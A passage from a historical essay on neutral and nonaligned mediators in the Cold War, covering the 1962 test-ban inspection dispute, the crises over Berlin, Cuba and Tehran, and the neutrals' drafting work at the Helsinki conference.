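Wright saw that a state would invite inspectors only when it had nothing to hide. He recalled that Tsarapkin himself had said in 1959 that a state which broke the treaty would "never allow" an inspection team into its territory. Wright raised the possibility that the treaty could treat a refusal to invite inspectors as a breach, which would free the other parties from their obligations. Moscow could then refuse a visit only at the risk of losing the treaty. Without such a clause, he argued, the others would have to decide whether to denounce a treaty that nobody had formally broken.

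The eight did not press either reading. Brazil's delegate, João de Araújo Castro, had grown tired of what he called the "courtroom debate" over their text. He said the eight would accept any reading of a disputed paragraph that the nuclear powers could agree on, so long as it ended all tests.

On 27 August the United States and Britain offered Moscow a choice of two draft treaties, one banning all tests with required inspections and one exempting underground tests, which needed no inspectors. Moscow rejected both. Two days later it proposed banning tests in the three other environments and halting underground tests until the powers found a permanent solution, possibly based on the eight nations' memorandum.

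Votes in the UN General Assembly tested how much of the memorandum each side accepted. One paragraph of a resolution sponsored by 37 states recommended that, if there was no full treaty by 1 January 1963, the powers should immediately ban tests in the three environments and suspend them underground. An international scientific commission would identify suspicious tremors in the meantime. The Soviet bloc cast the only ten votes against that paragraph, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the debate. The United States and Britain voted against another paragraph, which called for all tests to stop by the same date. The whole resolution passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. Moscow had praised the idea of a scientific commission in April, but opposed it when the proposal required effective identification.

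### Three inspections or seven

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Moscow again offered three inspections a year. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the test ban, remembered this in his ADST interview as the first time the Soviets had accepted inspections, though the Soviet delegate had offered the same number in 1960. The United States was by then asking for seven or eight. Goodby thought Washington might have gone down to five, but he and most of his colleagues doubted the Senate would approve a treaty with only three.

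The difference looks small beside the number of tremors. American and British experts met in Washington in March 1962, and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) gives their conclusions. Western stations outside the Soviet Union could detect about 125 shallow Soviet events a year, down to a magnitude of about 4.75. They might detect 300 by 1965 with better equipment. The Geneva network of 1958, which could not be ready much before then, would detect about 1,000. Dividing the quotas by these figures gives the share of events that inspectors could have visited:

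| Shallow Soviet events detected each year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 125 (western stations in 1962) | 2.4% | 5.6% | 16% |
| About 300 (western goal for 1965) | 1% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| About 1,000 (Geneva network) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2% |

If the Soviet Union had hidden one test among 125 seismic events and the inspectors had picked sites at random, three visits would have given them about one chance in 42 of choosing the right one, and seven visits about one in 18. Better instruments would have reduced these odds by detecting more small tremors, unless experts also got better at ruling out earthquakes. In 1962 the experts could rule out only large ones, and they saw no prospect of proving by seismic means alone that an event was an explosion.

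Inspectors would have gone first to tremors in places where earthquakes were rare, and a government planning a secret test would have had to allow for that. Even if they had chosen the right tremor, they would have had to search roughly 300 to 1,250 square kilometres, because the experts could locate a tremor only to within 10 to 20 kilometres. What inspectors could do on arrival therefore mattered at least as much as the number of visits.

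The Americans asked Moscow to describe what an inspection would involve before the two sides agreed on how many to allow. The Soviets refused to discuss this and insisted on three inspections. The two governments made progress on placing automatic seismographs in each other's territory, and Goodby took a National Geographic map to the Soviet mission, marked with crosses where the American instruments would go.

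No seismological calculation showed that seven inspections were adequate and three were not. Jacobson and Stein report that many of the American scientists at the 1959 talks had already concluded that the number was essentially a political question. Washington's position depended on votes in the Senate, and Moscow's on how many foreigners the leadership would let in. A drafting committee of neutral diplomats had little influence over either.

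### The Moscow treaty

In April 1963 senior American officials were still discussing whether there was any reason to believe Moscow wanted a treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). That summer President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev welcomed the announcement in a speech in East Berlin. In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests.

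Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to seek a full ban and, if that failed, to settle for the limited one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on 15 July and initialled a treaty on 25 July. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to Goodby, the text was, with very minor changes, the one he and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had drafted in the summer of 1962.

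The treaty dealt with fallout, as the National Security Archive (2003) points out, and the powers could go on testing underground. They therefore did not need the memorandum's provisions for underground tests, which were the agreed system of posts, the commission and the disputed visits. Each side could watch for the remaining kinds of test with its own instruments, as the West had proposed in September 1961 and Moscow in November.

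None of the eight took part in the Moscow talks, and it is hard to see what they would have added. Clemens and Griffiths count four earlier Western offers of a limited ban, the first in April 1959. In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a halt to underground tests in the meantime. Goodby thought the shock of the Cuban crisis, the Soviet break with China and Kennedy's public commitment all contributed to this change.

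### What the ambiguity achieved

The memorandum's vague wording probably kept the talks alive. According to Dean, the subcommittee spent its first eight meetings repeating the arguments of 1961, and from the ninth it argued almost entirely about the memorandum. Moscow would have refused a text that required countries to admit inspectors, and Washington would have refused one that made inspection optional. By August, the western delegations had dropped their demand for foreign staff, and Kuznetsov was at least describing circumstances in which inspectors might come.

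But the same wording allowed each power to claim the support of the eight without changing its position on inspection. The American delegates used the memorandum to look flexible, and the Soviet government used it to portray the West as the obstacle. The eight might have exposed this by saying what they meant, but they would have risked alienating one side. India's plan for the Korean prisoners was far more exact, and the belligerents eventually adopted most of it because they wanted an armistice. In 1962 neither side wanted a full test ban enough to accept the other's terms.

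The memorandum therefore deserves credit for several months of more useful talks, but very little for the treaty. Being outside the blocs did help the eight get a hearing. Moscow described their proposal as the product of "sincere concern", and the American delegates wanted Washington to mention it publicly to show that the government took it seriously. Neither power wanted to be the one that turned down the nonaligned states, which gave the eight some influence over what the powers discussed but much less over what they would accept.

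Britain had more influence over the substance than the eight did, although it was a NATO member and a nuclear power. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, suggested a fixed annual number of inspections in 1959, and Khrushchev took up the idea. In 1960 both Moscow and Washington accepted a British plan for staffing the control commission. Macmillan also had a kind of access to Kennedy that none of the eight had. Goodby, who called Macmillan the "unsung hero" of the test ban, recalled that when he wanted Kennedy to consider an idea, he gave it to the British embassy, which sent it to London so that Macmillan could put it to the president.

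The eight also could not settle the technical dispute. Moscow maintained that national stations could already identify every underground test, and Wright challenged Kuznetsov to show how. A third party with its own seismic evidence might have tested that claim, but in 1962 the eight could only propose that someone else do so. Sweden later trained seismologists who could do such work.

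## Go-betweens in three crises: Berlin 1961, Cuba 1962 and Tehran 1979–1981

The eight governments at Geneva had months to argue over the words "could invite". Leaders who want to step back from a crisis have less time, and their allies and opponents are watching. Nonaligned and neutral states offered to help in the crises over Berlin in 1961, Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the American hostages in Iran from 1979 to 1981. They achieved very little over Berlin and a great deal in Tehran, and historians still disagree about how much they achieved over Cuba.

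### The Belgrade appeals

West Berlin was a western enclave inside communist East Germany. American, British and French troops had been there since 1945 and reached the city across East German territory. In 1961 Khrushchev threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year. The western powers would then have to request access from a government they did not recognise. Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about this in Vienna in June without reaching agreement, and in August East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall.

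Many of the nonaligned leaders who met at Belgrade on 1 September had come to talk about colonialism. Nehru persuaded them to put the danger of war first, according to *Belgrade*, a pamphlet by Homer Jack, an American disarmament campaigner who attended as an observer. Some wanted the conference to acknowledge that two German states existed, but Nehru replied that the great powers were proud nations and might react badly if outsiders suggested terms. The drafting committee reportedly sided with India by 15 votes to 9.

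The leaders therefore sent Kennedy and Khrushchev almost identical letters that asked them to negotiate directly and left the terms to them. Nehru and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana delivered one in Moscow on 6 September. Sukarno of Indonesia and Modibo Keita of Mali took the other to Washington a week later.

Khrushchev told his visitors that another meeting with Kennedy would probably just repeat Vienna, according to the Soviet minutes in UMD Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). He wanted the nonaligned states instead to recognise East Germany and vote to admit both German states to the UN. He also thought they could make it easier for Kennedy to compromise. Kennedy had won his election narrowly, and his opponents would accuse him of cowardice if he gave way to Moscow, but he could justify giving way to world opinion. Nehru answered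 that there were limits to what the nonaligned states could do, and that they had proposed the meeting themselves so that neither side would lose prestige by asking for it.

This was a sensible idea, but the messengers had already lost much of their credibility in Washington. Moscow had announced just before the conference that it would resume nuclear testing, and the final declaration did not criticise the decision. Jack, who sympathised with the nonaligned states, called this a double standard. Some delegates told him that public criticism would not have stopped the tests and would have weakened Khrushchev against worse rivals at home.

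*Time* reported that Kennedy hardly hid his irritation at the visit. He replied in *Letter to the Presidents of Indonesia and Mali Concerning the Message* (Kennedy, 1961) that he would use "existing and appropriate channels" and that a badly prepared summit could make matters worse. He pointed out that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would soon be in New York anyway.

On 16 September Indonesia's foreign minister, Subandrio, told Khrushchev about the Washington talks. He said Kennedy's main worry was who would guarantee access to West Berlin, since East Germany might cancel any promise it made. Khrushchev replied that only East Germany could legally permit anyone to cross its territory, but that he would accept an international guarantee, with troops from neutral countries, the UN or the four wartime allies stationed in the city.

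The Soviet minutes, UMD Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and Subandrio* (1961), also show that this added little. Khrushchev had already explained his position to the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, and was sure that Fanfani had informed Kennedy. Italy was in NATO and was a more convincing messenger than Indonesia, which Kennedy had accused to Sukarno's face of siding with Moscow.

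Kennedy and Khrushchev never met again. On 17 October Khrushchev offered to drop his deadline if the West showed it was ready to negotiate, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev addresses 22nd Congress of Soviet Communist Party*. The Belgrade letters may have helped a little, but there is no sign that they changed his mind. Later that month American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet spy whom Robert had been meeting for six months. The Soviet tanks began to pull back the next morning, according to an account published by the Atlantic Council.

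Historians have asked whether Washington wasted a chance. Rakove's *Two Roads to Belgrade* contrasts Kennedy's standoffish approach to the conference with Britain's, which was to quietly encourage moderate governments to attend. Gerits, in a review, doubts that the chance was real, because American diplomats saw the participants as potential Cold War proxies rather than independent actors. Washington's approach probably made little difference to Berlin, since the letters asked two leaders to talk to each other when they already had embassies, foreign ministers and a private channel.

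The conference may have mattered more for the next crisis. Moscow wanted to replace the UN secretary-general with a "troika" of three officials, each with a veto. Most of the leaders who raised the matter at Belgrade opposed this, and only the Cuban president, Osvaldo Dorticós, supported it outright. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash later that month, and in November the UN gave his job to one man, U Thant of Burma, who had been a delegate at Belgrade. A troika would have had trouble agreeing on any message to Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962, let alone sending one within hours.

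### U Thant and the Soviet ships

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island to keep out further weapons. He called the blockade a "quarantine" because the word sounded less warlike. Almost half the members of the UN, most of them nonaligned, asked U Thant, the acting Secretary-General, to step in. The representative of Cyprus organised their appeal. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk 2009) reconstructs what Thant did from American, Soviet and UN records.

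The quarantine took effect on 24 October. That afternoon Thant told the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, that he was about to ask both leaders for a pause of two to three weeks, during which the Soviet Union would stop shipping arms to Cuba and the United States would stop searching ships. Stevenson asked him to wait a day because the message did not mention the missiles, but Thant sent it anyway. In the Security Council that night he suggested that the weapons might be withdrawn if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, reproached him for not condemning the blockade, and Macmillan told Kennedy that Thant's appeal was "a very dangerous message".

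Kennedy then received a furious letter from Khrushchev, who said he would not order his captains to obey the American navy. Many Soviet ships had turned back, but others were still coming. At about 11:15 p.m. Kennedy telephoned George Ball, the under secretary of state, and suggested that Thant ask Khrushchev to hold the remaining ships, so that the Soviets could stop "without looking like they completely crawled down". Stevenson got Thant out of bed to ask him to do this.

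At 10:30 a.m. on 25 October, Stevenson handed Thant a typed page with four points for his message. Dorn and Pauk found the page in the UN archives. Thant sent the appeal at 2:26 p.m. as his own proposal, in almost the same words. He asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships out of the interception area for a limited time, and asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation with them. About an hour later, Khrushchev's warm acceptance of the first appeal arrived, which embarrassed Zorin. Kennedy told Macmillan that evening that he did not want to sink a ship while Thant was supposedly arranging for the Russians to stay away.

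**26 October.** Khrushchev also accepted the second appeal, but warned that his ships could not wait long. Rusk, the secretary of state, persuaded his colleagues to delay two further steps, night flights with flares and a ban on fuel shipments, to give Thant's talks a chance. Thant again proposed trading the missiles for a promise not to invade, first to Stevenson and then by telephone to Rusk. A KGB officer suggested much the same to an American journalist. That night Khrushchev offered a similar bargain in a long letter.

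On 27 October, Khrushchev added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. As a Soviet-chartered ship, the *Grozny*, neared the quarantine line, Kennedy asked Thant to tell Moscow exactly where the line was. News then arrived that an American U-2 spy plane had been shot down over Cuba and its pilot killed.

**28 October.** Khrushchev agreed in public to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade.

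### The missiles in Turkey

Thant had no part in the other half of the bargain. On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that the United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey. He insisted on secrecy and said that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it. Most of the president's crisis advisers did not know about the promise. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the deal out of the text.

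The president thought the Jupiters were militarily useless and that the trade would look fair to "any rational man". But Turkey had just rejected it, and the trade would have looked like selling out an ally under threat. A go-between was a drawback for this kind of concession because it meant one more person who might reveal it.

Kennedy also prepared in case secrecy failed. At his request, Rusk gave a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former UN official then at Columbia University. If Rusk gave the signal, Cordier would pass the statement to Thant, who would propose exchanging the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey as a UN plan. Kennedy could then publicly accept from the secretary-general an exchange he could not be seen to concede to Khrushchev. He never had to use this plan, but it shows he understood that his brother could make a concession that had to stay secret, while Thant could publicly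 propose one.

### Three ways to reach Castro

Washington could talk to Moscow directly, but it had broken off relations with Cuba in January 1961. Switzerland had represented American interests in Havana since then. On 23 October Rusk asked the Swiss to find out whether Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, wanted normal relations with the United States. According to a telegram listed by the Swiss FDFA, Washington was willing to negotiate if Cuba did not form an alliance with the Soviet Union. The Swiss ambassador, Emil Stadelhofer, was to raise the subject without revealing who had suggested it.

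Kennedy tried the same approach through Brazil, which still had relations with Cuba and was one of the eight mediators at Geneva. Hershberg's *The United States, Brazil, and the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 (Part 1)* describes a secret attempt to have the Brazilians carry a message to Castro, meant to draw him away from Moscow with the prospect of better relations with Washington. Brazil, for its part, was promoting a nuclear-free zone in Latin America at the UN and hoped that reconciling Cuba with the United States would raise the standing of its independent foreign policy. President João Goulart sent General Albino Silva to Havana, but the effort failed. Silva arrived on 29 October, a day after Khrushchev had settled the matter without consulting Castro.

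Thant flew to Havana on 30 October to ask Castro to let UN inspectors watch the Soviets dismantle the missiles, as Khrushchev had agreed. Castro, furious with both superpowers, refused and would not even let Thant leave one or two aides behind. Harlan Cleveland, then an assistant secretary of state, later said that Washington had never expected Castro to agree, but wanted someone other than the United States to ask. The trip was still useful because the Soviet general in charge of the missiles gave Thant the numbers of rockets and launchers and said his men would finish dismantling them on 2 November.

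Third parties did better with practical matters. Stadelhofer took Castro an urgent message that the flares American aircraft would drop to photograph the missile sites at night were not bombs. The Swiss FDFA's *1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* also credits Switzerland with working to bring home the U-2 pilot's body. Dorn and Pauk report that Castro promised Thant he would return it, so Switzerland and Thant probably both deserve credit.

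In the end the superpowers did their own checking. Thant suggested that the Red Cross inspect Soviet ships, and both governments agreed at first. A Soviet and Cuban draft proposed inspectors from nonaligned countries, who would also have inspected Florida. Neither plan was carried out. Instead, under an arrangement negotiated at talks that Thant hosted in New York, Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on their decks, and American ships and aircraft came close enough to count them.

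Switzerland continued to represent the United States in Cuba for more than half a century after the crisis. From 1977 American diplomats worked in Havana again, formally as a section of the Swiss embassy, and from 1991 Switzerland also represented Cuba in Washington. Both mandates ended in July 2015, when the United States and Cuba reopened their embassies. Foreign Policy (2015) describes the Swiss ambassador in Washington unscrewing the plate that identified his country as Cuba's protecting power.

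### How much did U Thant matter?

For a long time most histories hardly mentioned U Thant. In the traditional account Kennedy's firmness made Khrushchev back down, and in the revisionist one Kennedy risked a nuclear war for domestic political reasons. Dorn and Pauk argue that both versions leave out a mediator who influenced each leader. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with Armageddon*, goes further and suggests that the crisis might not have ended peacefully without the UN. The historian Thant Myint-U (2025), in *U Thant helped save the world from nuclear war in 1962*, also wants to restore his grandfather's reputation.

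Some of their case is weak. Stevenson told the Senate in 1963 that Thant's intervention had diverted the Soviet ships. But Kennedy's advisers discussed the ships that had turned round, including those they most suspected of carrying weapons, before they discussed Thant's first appeal. Thant also may not have been the first to propose trading the missiles for a promise not to invade. He said he took the idea from a speech Dorticós gave at the UN on 8 October. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official may have suggested it to him, in which case Khrushchev was using Thant much as Kennedy did.

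Khrushchev also had stronger reasons to settle. American forces were one step short of their highest alert, and Castro was warning him that an invasion was almost certain. On the morning of 28 October, before Dobrynin's report of his meeting with Robert Kennedy had arrived, Khrushchev told his colleagues that they had to retreat. The secret promise on Turkey therefore only confirmed his decision, and the direct channel deserves somewhat less credit than it usually gets.

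Thant's contribution is clearest in his second appeal. Kennedy asked for it, Khrushchev complied within a day, and the Americans put off harsher measures while they waited. Kennedy might have held back anyway, as he was looking for reasons not to board a Soviet ship. But Thant gave him a reason he could explain to his generals, and let Khrushchev hold back his ships without obeying the American navy. The appeal delayed a confrontation by perhaps two days, during which the leaders reached a settlement mostly without Thant.

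### Algeria and the hostages in Tehran

On 4 November 1979 supporters of Iran's revolution, angry that the United States had admitted the deposed Shah, seized the American embassy in Tehran. They took 66 Americans hostage and held 52 of them for 444 days. President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets. In March 1980 a UN commission left Tehran without seeing the hostages. In April Carter broke off relations and tried to rescue the hostages by force, but the attempt failed. Switzerland became the protecting power for the United States in Iran, and Algeria became the protecting power for Iran in Washington.

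Iran began to show interest in a deal only in September 1980. The Shah had died in July and Iraq invaded in September, so Iran needed money and had less use for the hostages. According to the Algerian broadcaster ENTV, Iran's main conditions were that Washington release the frozen funds, drop its financial claims, return the Shah's wealth and stay out of Iran's internal affairs. On the eve of the American election in November, Iran agreed to negotiate through Algeria, but not directly with Washington, as ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022) recounts.

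Iran's new rulers could deal with Algeria without appearing to give in to the West, because Algeria had won independence from France in a long war and was one of the more radical members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Iran had itself joined the movement at the Havana conference of 1979. Algeria was an unlikely friend of the United States, but the Americans had an embassy in Algiers and could talk freely to the Algerian government.

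At first the Algerians only carried messages, but they gradually became more involved, according to Wikipedia's *Iran hostage crisis negotiations*. Around Christmas Iran accepted arbitration of American claims but demanded a $24 billion deposit, supposedly to cover its frozen assets and the Shah's fortune. Carter ignored the figure and invited the Algerians to Washington for consultations. He then sent a team led by Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher to Algiers for the rest of his presidency.

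The two governments still had to accept obligations to each other without signing a joint agreement. Algeria proposed issuing its own declaration of what each side would do. NESA Center's *40 Years Later* credits this idea with getting round the deadlock over money. The declaration, in Schlager Group's *Algiers Accords* (1981), opens by saying that both governments had asked Algeria to serve as an intermediary. Iran and the United States each accepted it on 19 January 1981, along with a second Algerian declaration, which dealt with claims.

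The exchange itself was a problem of trust, since Iran would not release the hostages before it saw the money, and the United States would not pay before it saw the hostages. The accords solved it with an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done their part:

1. The United States moved about 8 billion dollars of Iran's assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
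2. The central bank confirmed that the money had arrived, and Iran then had to let the 52 hostages leave.
3. Algeria certified that they had left Iran, and its central bank released the money.

Iran received only about 2.9 billion dollars of this at once. About 3.7 billion went to repay loans from American and other banks, and the remaining 1.4 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts.

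The lawsuits that American companies had brought against Iran in American courts, over lost property and broken contracts, took longer to resolve. The United States agreed to end these cases and send the claims to a new nine-member tribunal in The Hague. Each government would choose three members, and those six would choose the other three. Iran set aside $1 billion from its returned assets to pay successful American claimants and promised to top up the fund whenever it fell below $500 million. The United States also promised not to intervene in Iran's affairs and to freeze the Shah's property while Iran sued for it.

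The hostages flew to Algiers on 20 January, just after Ronald Reagan had replaced Carter. A State Department spokesman said the new administration would have to study the agreements before committing itself to them. The Algerian government was "deeply concerned" and asked for an explanation, according to a note to the department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*. In February, Reagan decided to honour the agreements. Because the promises were in an Algerian declaration, breaking them would have offended Algeria as well as Iran.

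### Who else could have done it?

A third party was closer to indispensable in Tehran than in Berlin or Cuba, because Iran refused direct negotiations and neither government would hand over what it held on the other's word. The third party did not necessarily have to be nonaligned. In September 1980 West Germany, a NATO member, arranged a secret meeting in Bonn where Christopher and an Iranian envoy discussed terms. Neutral Switzerland was already in Tehran and could carry notes, but Iran chose Algeria for the main negotiation. Algeria's advantage was that Iran's revolutionaries trusted it. The UN's failure earlier that year suggests that impartiality alone would not have been enough. Because the dispute was not between the two blocs, it is weaker evidence than Korea for the value of belonging to neither.

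Few people could have acted as go-between over Cuba. Kennedy listened to Macmillan, who even offered to immobilise Britain's Thor missiles under UN supervision to help Khrushchev save face. But if Britain had asked Khrushchev to stop his ships, he could only have presented the request as a western demand. Nehru might have served, but China had attacked India on 20 October. Thant was better placed because he held an office that both superpowers had accepted and came from a country in neither camp. An American or Soviet secretary-general could not have given Kennedy's words the same cover.

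## Finland, Austria and Switzerland in arms talks and the Helsinki conference

The crises over Cuba and Tehran needed go-betweens for days or months, but from 1969 the two blocs also held negotiations that lasted years, mostly in Helsinki, Vienna and Geneva. The neutral states hosted the talks on nuclear weapons and troop cuts without taking part in them. At the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), where 35 states negotiated the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, they took part and helped to write the text.

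### Hosting

American and Soviet delegations began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on long-range nuclear missiles and defences against them, in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Moscow had wanted to meet in Helsinki and Washington had wanted Vienna, so the delegations alternated between the two cities until 1972. Finland and Austria hosted the talks but had no say in their substance. When the talks stalled over whether to limit defensive weapons before offensive ones, Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, settled the matter privately with Dobrynin in Washington. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreements in Moscow.

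Vienna also hosted two summits, but little came of either, as Austria in USA's *Austrians as Cold War Mediators* acknowledges. The Kennedy–Khrushchev meeting of 1961 did not settle the dispute over Berlin. Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty there in June 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it.

The talks on cutting troops in central Europe lasted longest. Twelve NATO members and seven Warsaw Pact members opened them in Vienna on 30 October 1973, without the neutral and nonaligned states. Nixon wanted the talks partly because he hoped visible progress would head off pressure at home for the United States to withdraw troops on its own. The two alliances could not agree on how many soldiers there were. Western estimates of the eastern ground forces exceeded the eastern figures by about 150,000. Nobody asked Austria to count the troops, and it had no means of doing so. The talks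 ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

A month later the members of the two alliances started new talks on conventional forces, again in Vienna and again without the neutrals. They had a treaty in twenty months. The venue was the same, so it does not explain why these talks succeeded and the earlier ones failed. The difference was Soviet policy, which had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev.

A summit did not need a neutral host. In October 1986 Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik, although Iceland was a founding member of NATO and had an American air base. Gorbachev had suggested Iceland, with London as the alternative. The two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate whole classes of nuclear weapons, but failed because of Reagan's missile defence programme.

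Reykjavik is only one case, and it is easier to find a host for a weekend meeting than for a negotiation that keeps two delegations in a city for months. Choosing a neutral city also spared the rivals an argument over whose territory to meet on. Mueller, in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?*, describes how the Kremlin used its relations with Austria to advertise what a western country could gain by declaring itself neutral. Prestigious conferences suited that purpose, so the Soviets may have wanted neutral hosts partly to promote neutrality.

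### Finland's memorandum and the talks at Dipoli

The CSCE began as a Soviet project. On 17 March 1969, seven months after Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, the Warsaw Pact, meeting in Budapest, appealed for a conference on European security. It wanted the conference to confirm the borders drawn after the war. The Soviet and Hungarian ambassadors then suggested to the Finnish government that Helsinki might host it.

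Instead of passing this on unchanged, Finland sent out its own memorandum on 5 May. Bürgisser and Zala, in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, treat the memorandum as the step that gave the idea a procedure. The Finns offered to host the conference and a meeting to prepare it. They sent the memorandum to Washington and Ottawa as well as to European capitals, and most western and neutral governments replied that they would not come without the United States. The Finns also specified that taking part would not imply recognising anyone, which mattered because East Germany would attend and West Germany and its allies did not recognise it. Finland at the time recognised neither German state, so it could make the offer without embarrassment.

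The conference still had to wait for agreements between other states. West Germany signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, and the four wartime allies reached an agreement on Berlin in 1971. West Germany consented to preparatory talks only after the Berlin agreement took effect in June 1972. The talks opened on 22 November at Dipoli, a students' union building outside Helsinki, and lasted 199 days.

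The delegations at Dipoli decided everything by consensus, so any one of them could block a text. The members of the European Community had also chosen consensus over voting, so the neutrals did not impose the rule, but small states gained the most from it. The British ambassador, Thomas Elliott, thought it gave the neutral countries a reason to state their views and stick to them. Moscow could count on only six of the other delegations. Elliott enjoyed hearing Soviet diplomats defend their domestic policies against criticism from Liechtenstein in front of their allies.

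The need for consensus also let one state endanger the whole result. Near the end, when the delegations had agreed on all the major points, Malta did so by demanding that they admit the Arab states.

Much of the neutrals' work at Dipoli was clerical. In January 1973 the Swiss delegation sorted all the proposals into a single document so that detailed discussion could start. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden then coordinated the work on security. The proposals were eventually divided into four groups, which diplomats called baskets: security and the principles of relations between states; economic cooperation; human contacts, information and culture; and what should follow the conference. Putting these subjects together let the West insist that Moscow accept a text on families and newspapers in return for its text on borders.

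The neutrals also had their own aims. Switzerland wanted the other states to recognise its neutrality and adopt a Swiss system for settling disputes peacefully. The Final Act acknowledged neutrality, but the states did not adopt the system. Many Austrian families had relatives across the Iron Curtain, and Austria said openly that it wanted easier contacts for practical reasons.

### The package deal of July 1974

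During the main negotiations, which opened in Geneva in September 1973, nine states outside the alliances and the European Community came together as the N+N: neutral Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, nonaligned Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus, and the microstates Liechtenstein and San Marino. According to Gilde's *Keine neutralen Vermittler* (2011), the four neutrals and Yugoslavia formed the group's core.

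By June 1974 Swiss diplomats were telling their government that the conference was in crisis. The quarrel was over the third basket, in which Western governments wanted commitments to reunite families, allow visits and let in foreign newspapers. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a general reservation in the preamble, and a Bulgarian draft referred to each country's "laws and customs". Western governments thought this would cancel everything that came after it, because a government could promise to reunite families and then refuse an exit visa under its own law.

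The superpowers were the first to think of a solution, which was to move the reservation somewhere less harmful. After Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, visited Moscow in March, a Soviet official proposed mentioning each state's right to determine its "legislative and regulatory system" among the general principles in the first basket. The preamble to the third basket would then only refer to the principles. According to an editorial note by the U.S. State Department, Washington amended the proposal for the preamble because the Soviet wording would have ranked the principles above the other baskets. Washington suggested that the Soviet delegation or one of its allies present the amended proposal.

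By May they had settled on Finland instead. A series of American documents that opens with the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Kissinger* (1974) sets out the script the two governments agreed:

1. The Finns would table the wording in Geneva.
2. The Soviet delegation would react to it, perhaps by objecting at first.
3. The Americans would stay noncommittal, so that nobody suspected a deal.
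4. The Americans would then argue for the Finnish compromise among their NATO allies.

Finland submitted its two texts on 5 June. The nine members of the European Community called the language on "legislative and regulatory systems" out of the question. Six days later Kissinger discussed the proposal with Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, who asked what the Soviets thought of it. Kissinger said he had no way of knowing. One of Genscher's officials guessed that the Finns were unlikely to have taken such a risk alone. When a West German diplomat briefed the Nine on this conversation, rumours of a secret bargain spread, and the American delegation reported that it would have to be less active.

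The superpowers had agreed on the wording and found a neutral state to present it, but they still could not get it accepted because each side was afraid of making the first concession. Moscow wanted its reservation in the text at once, while the western delegations wanted Soviet concessions on families and publications before they gave it anything.

The seven neutral and nonaligned (N+N) delegations dealt with this by enlarging the deal. By 25 June they were assembling a package of the reservation, the whole preamble to the third basket, the short preambles to its sections, and specific texts, probably those on family reunification and access to printed information. The conference would register them all simultaneously. Algeria later used an escrow account to solve a similar problem for Iran and the United States. Anatoly Kovalev, the head of the Soviet delegation, told the Americans he was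 disappointed, because he had wanted a quick operation and the larger package required more concessions.

The N+N presented the finished package at the end of July. The table compares the two sides' positions with the wording in the Final Act. The Act's first principle appears in the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (2016).

| | Eastern position | Western position | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Human contacts are subject to each country's "laws and customs" | No such reservation in the third basket | Each state has the "right to determine its laws and regulations", under sovereign equality in the first basket |
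| Limits on that right | None | States must meet their international obligations | States using the right must conform to their obligations under international law |
| Preamble to the third basket | Special weight for non-intervention | Equal weight for all the principles, including human rights | Cooperation must respect the principles, with none singled out |

The Finnish text of 5 June had covered the first and last rows. The middle row was decisive for the West. Moscow could still refuse a visa under Soviet law, but other governments could now answer that Soviet law had to meet international obligations. The wording was ambiguous, like the phrase "could invite" in the test ban memorandum of 1962, but this time both sides signed. Gilde describes how applications to leave East Germany then jumped, with applicants citing the Final Act, and how dissidents in Moscow and Czechoslovakia founded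 groups that held their governments to it.

### Belgrade and Madrid

The Final Act promised a further meeting in Belgrade, and diplomats gathered there in June 1977 to fix the agenda. The British and Americans proposed three items, beginning with a review of how well governments had kept their promises. The Soviet Union wanted one undivided item, copied from the Final Act, so that the review would be absorbed into general discussion. The N+N kept the Soviet wording and used dashes to split it into two paragraphs, one about the past and one about the future, but the Soviet delegation would not accept the dashes.

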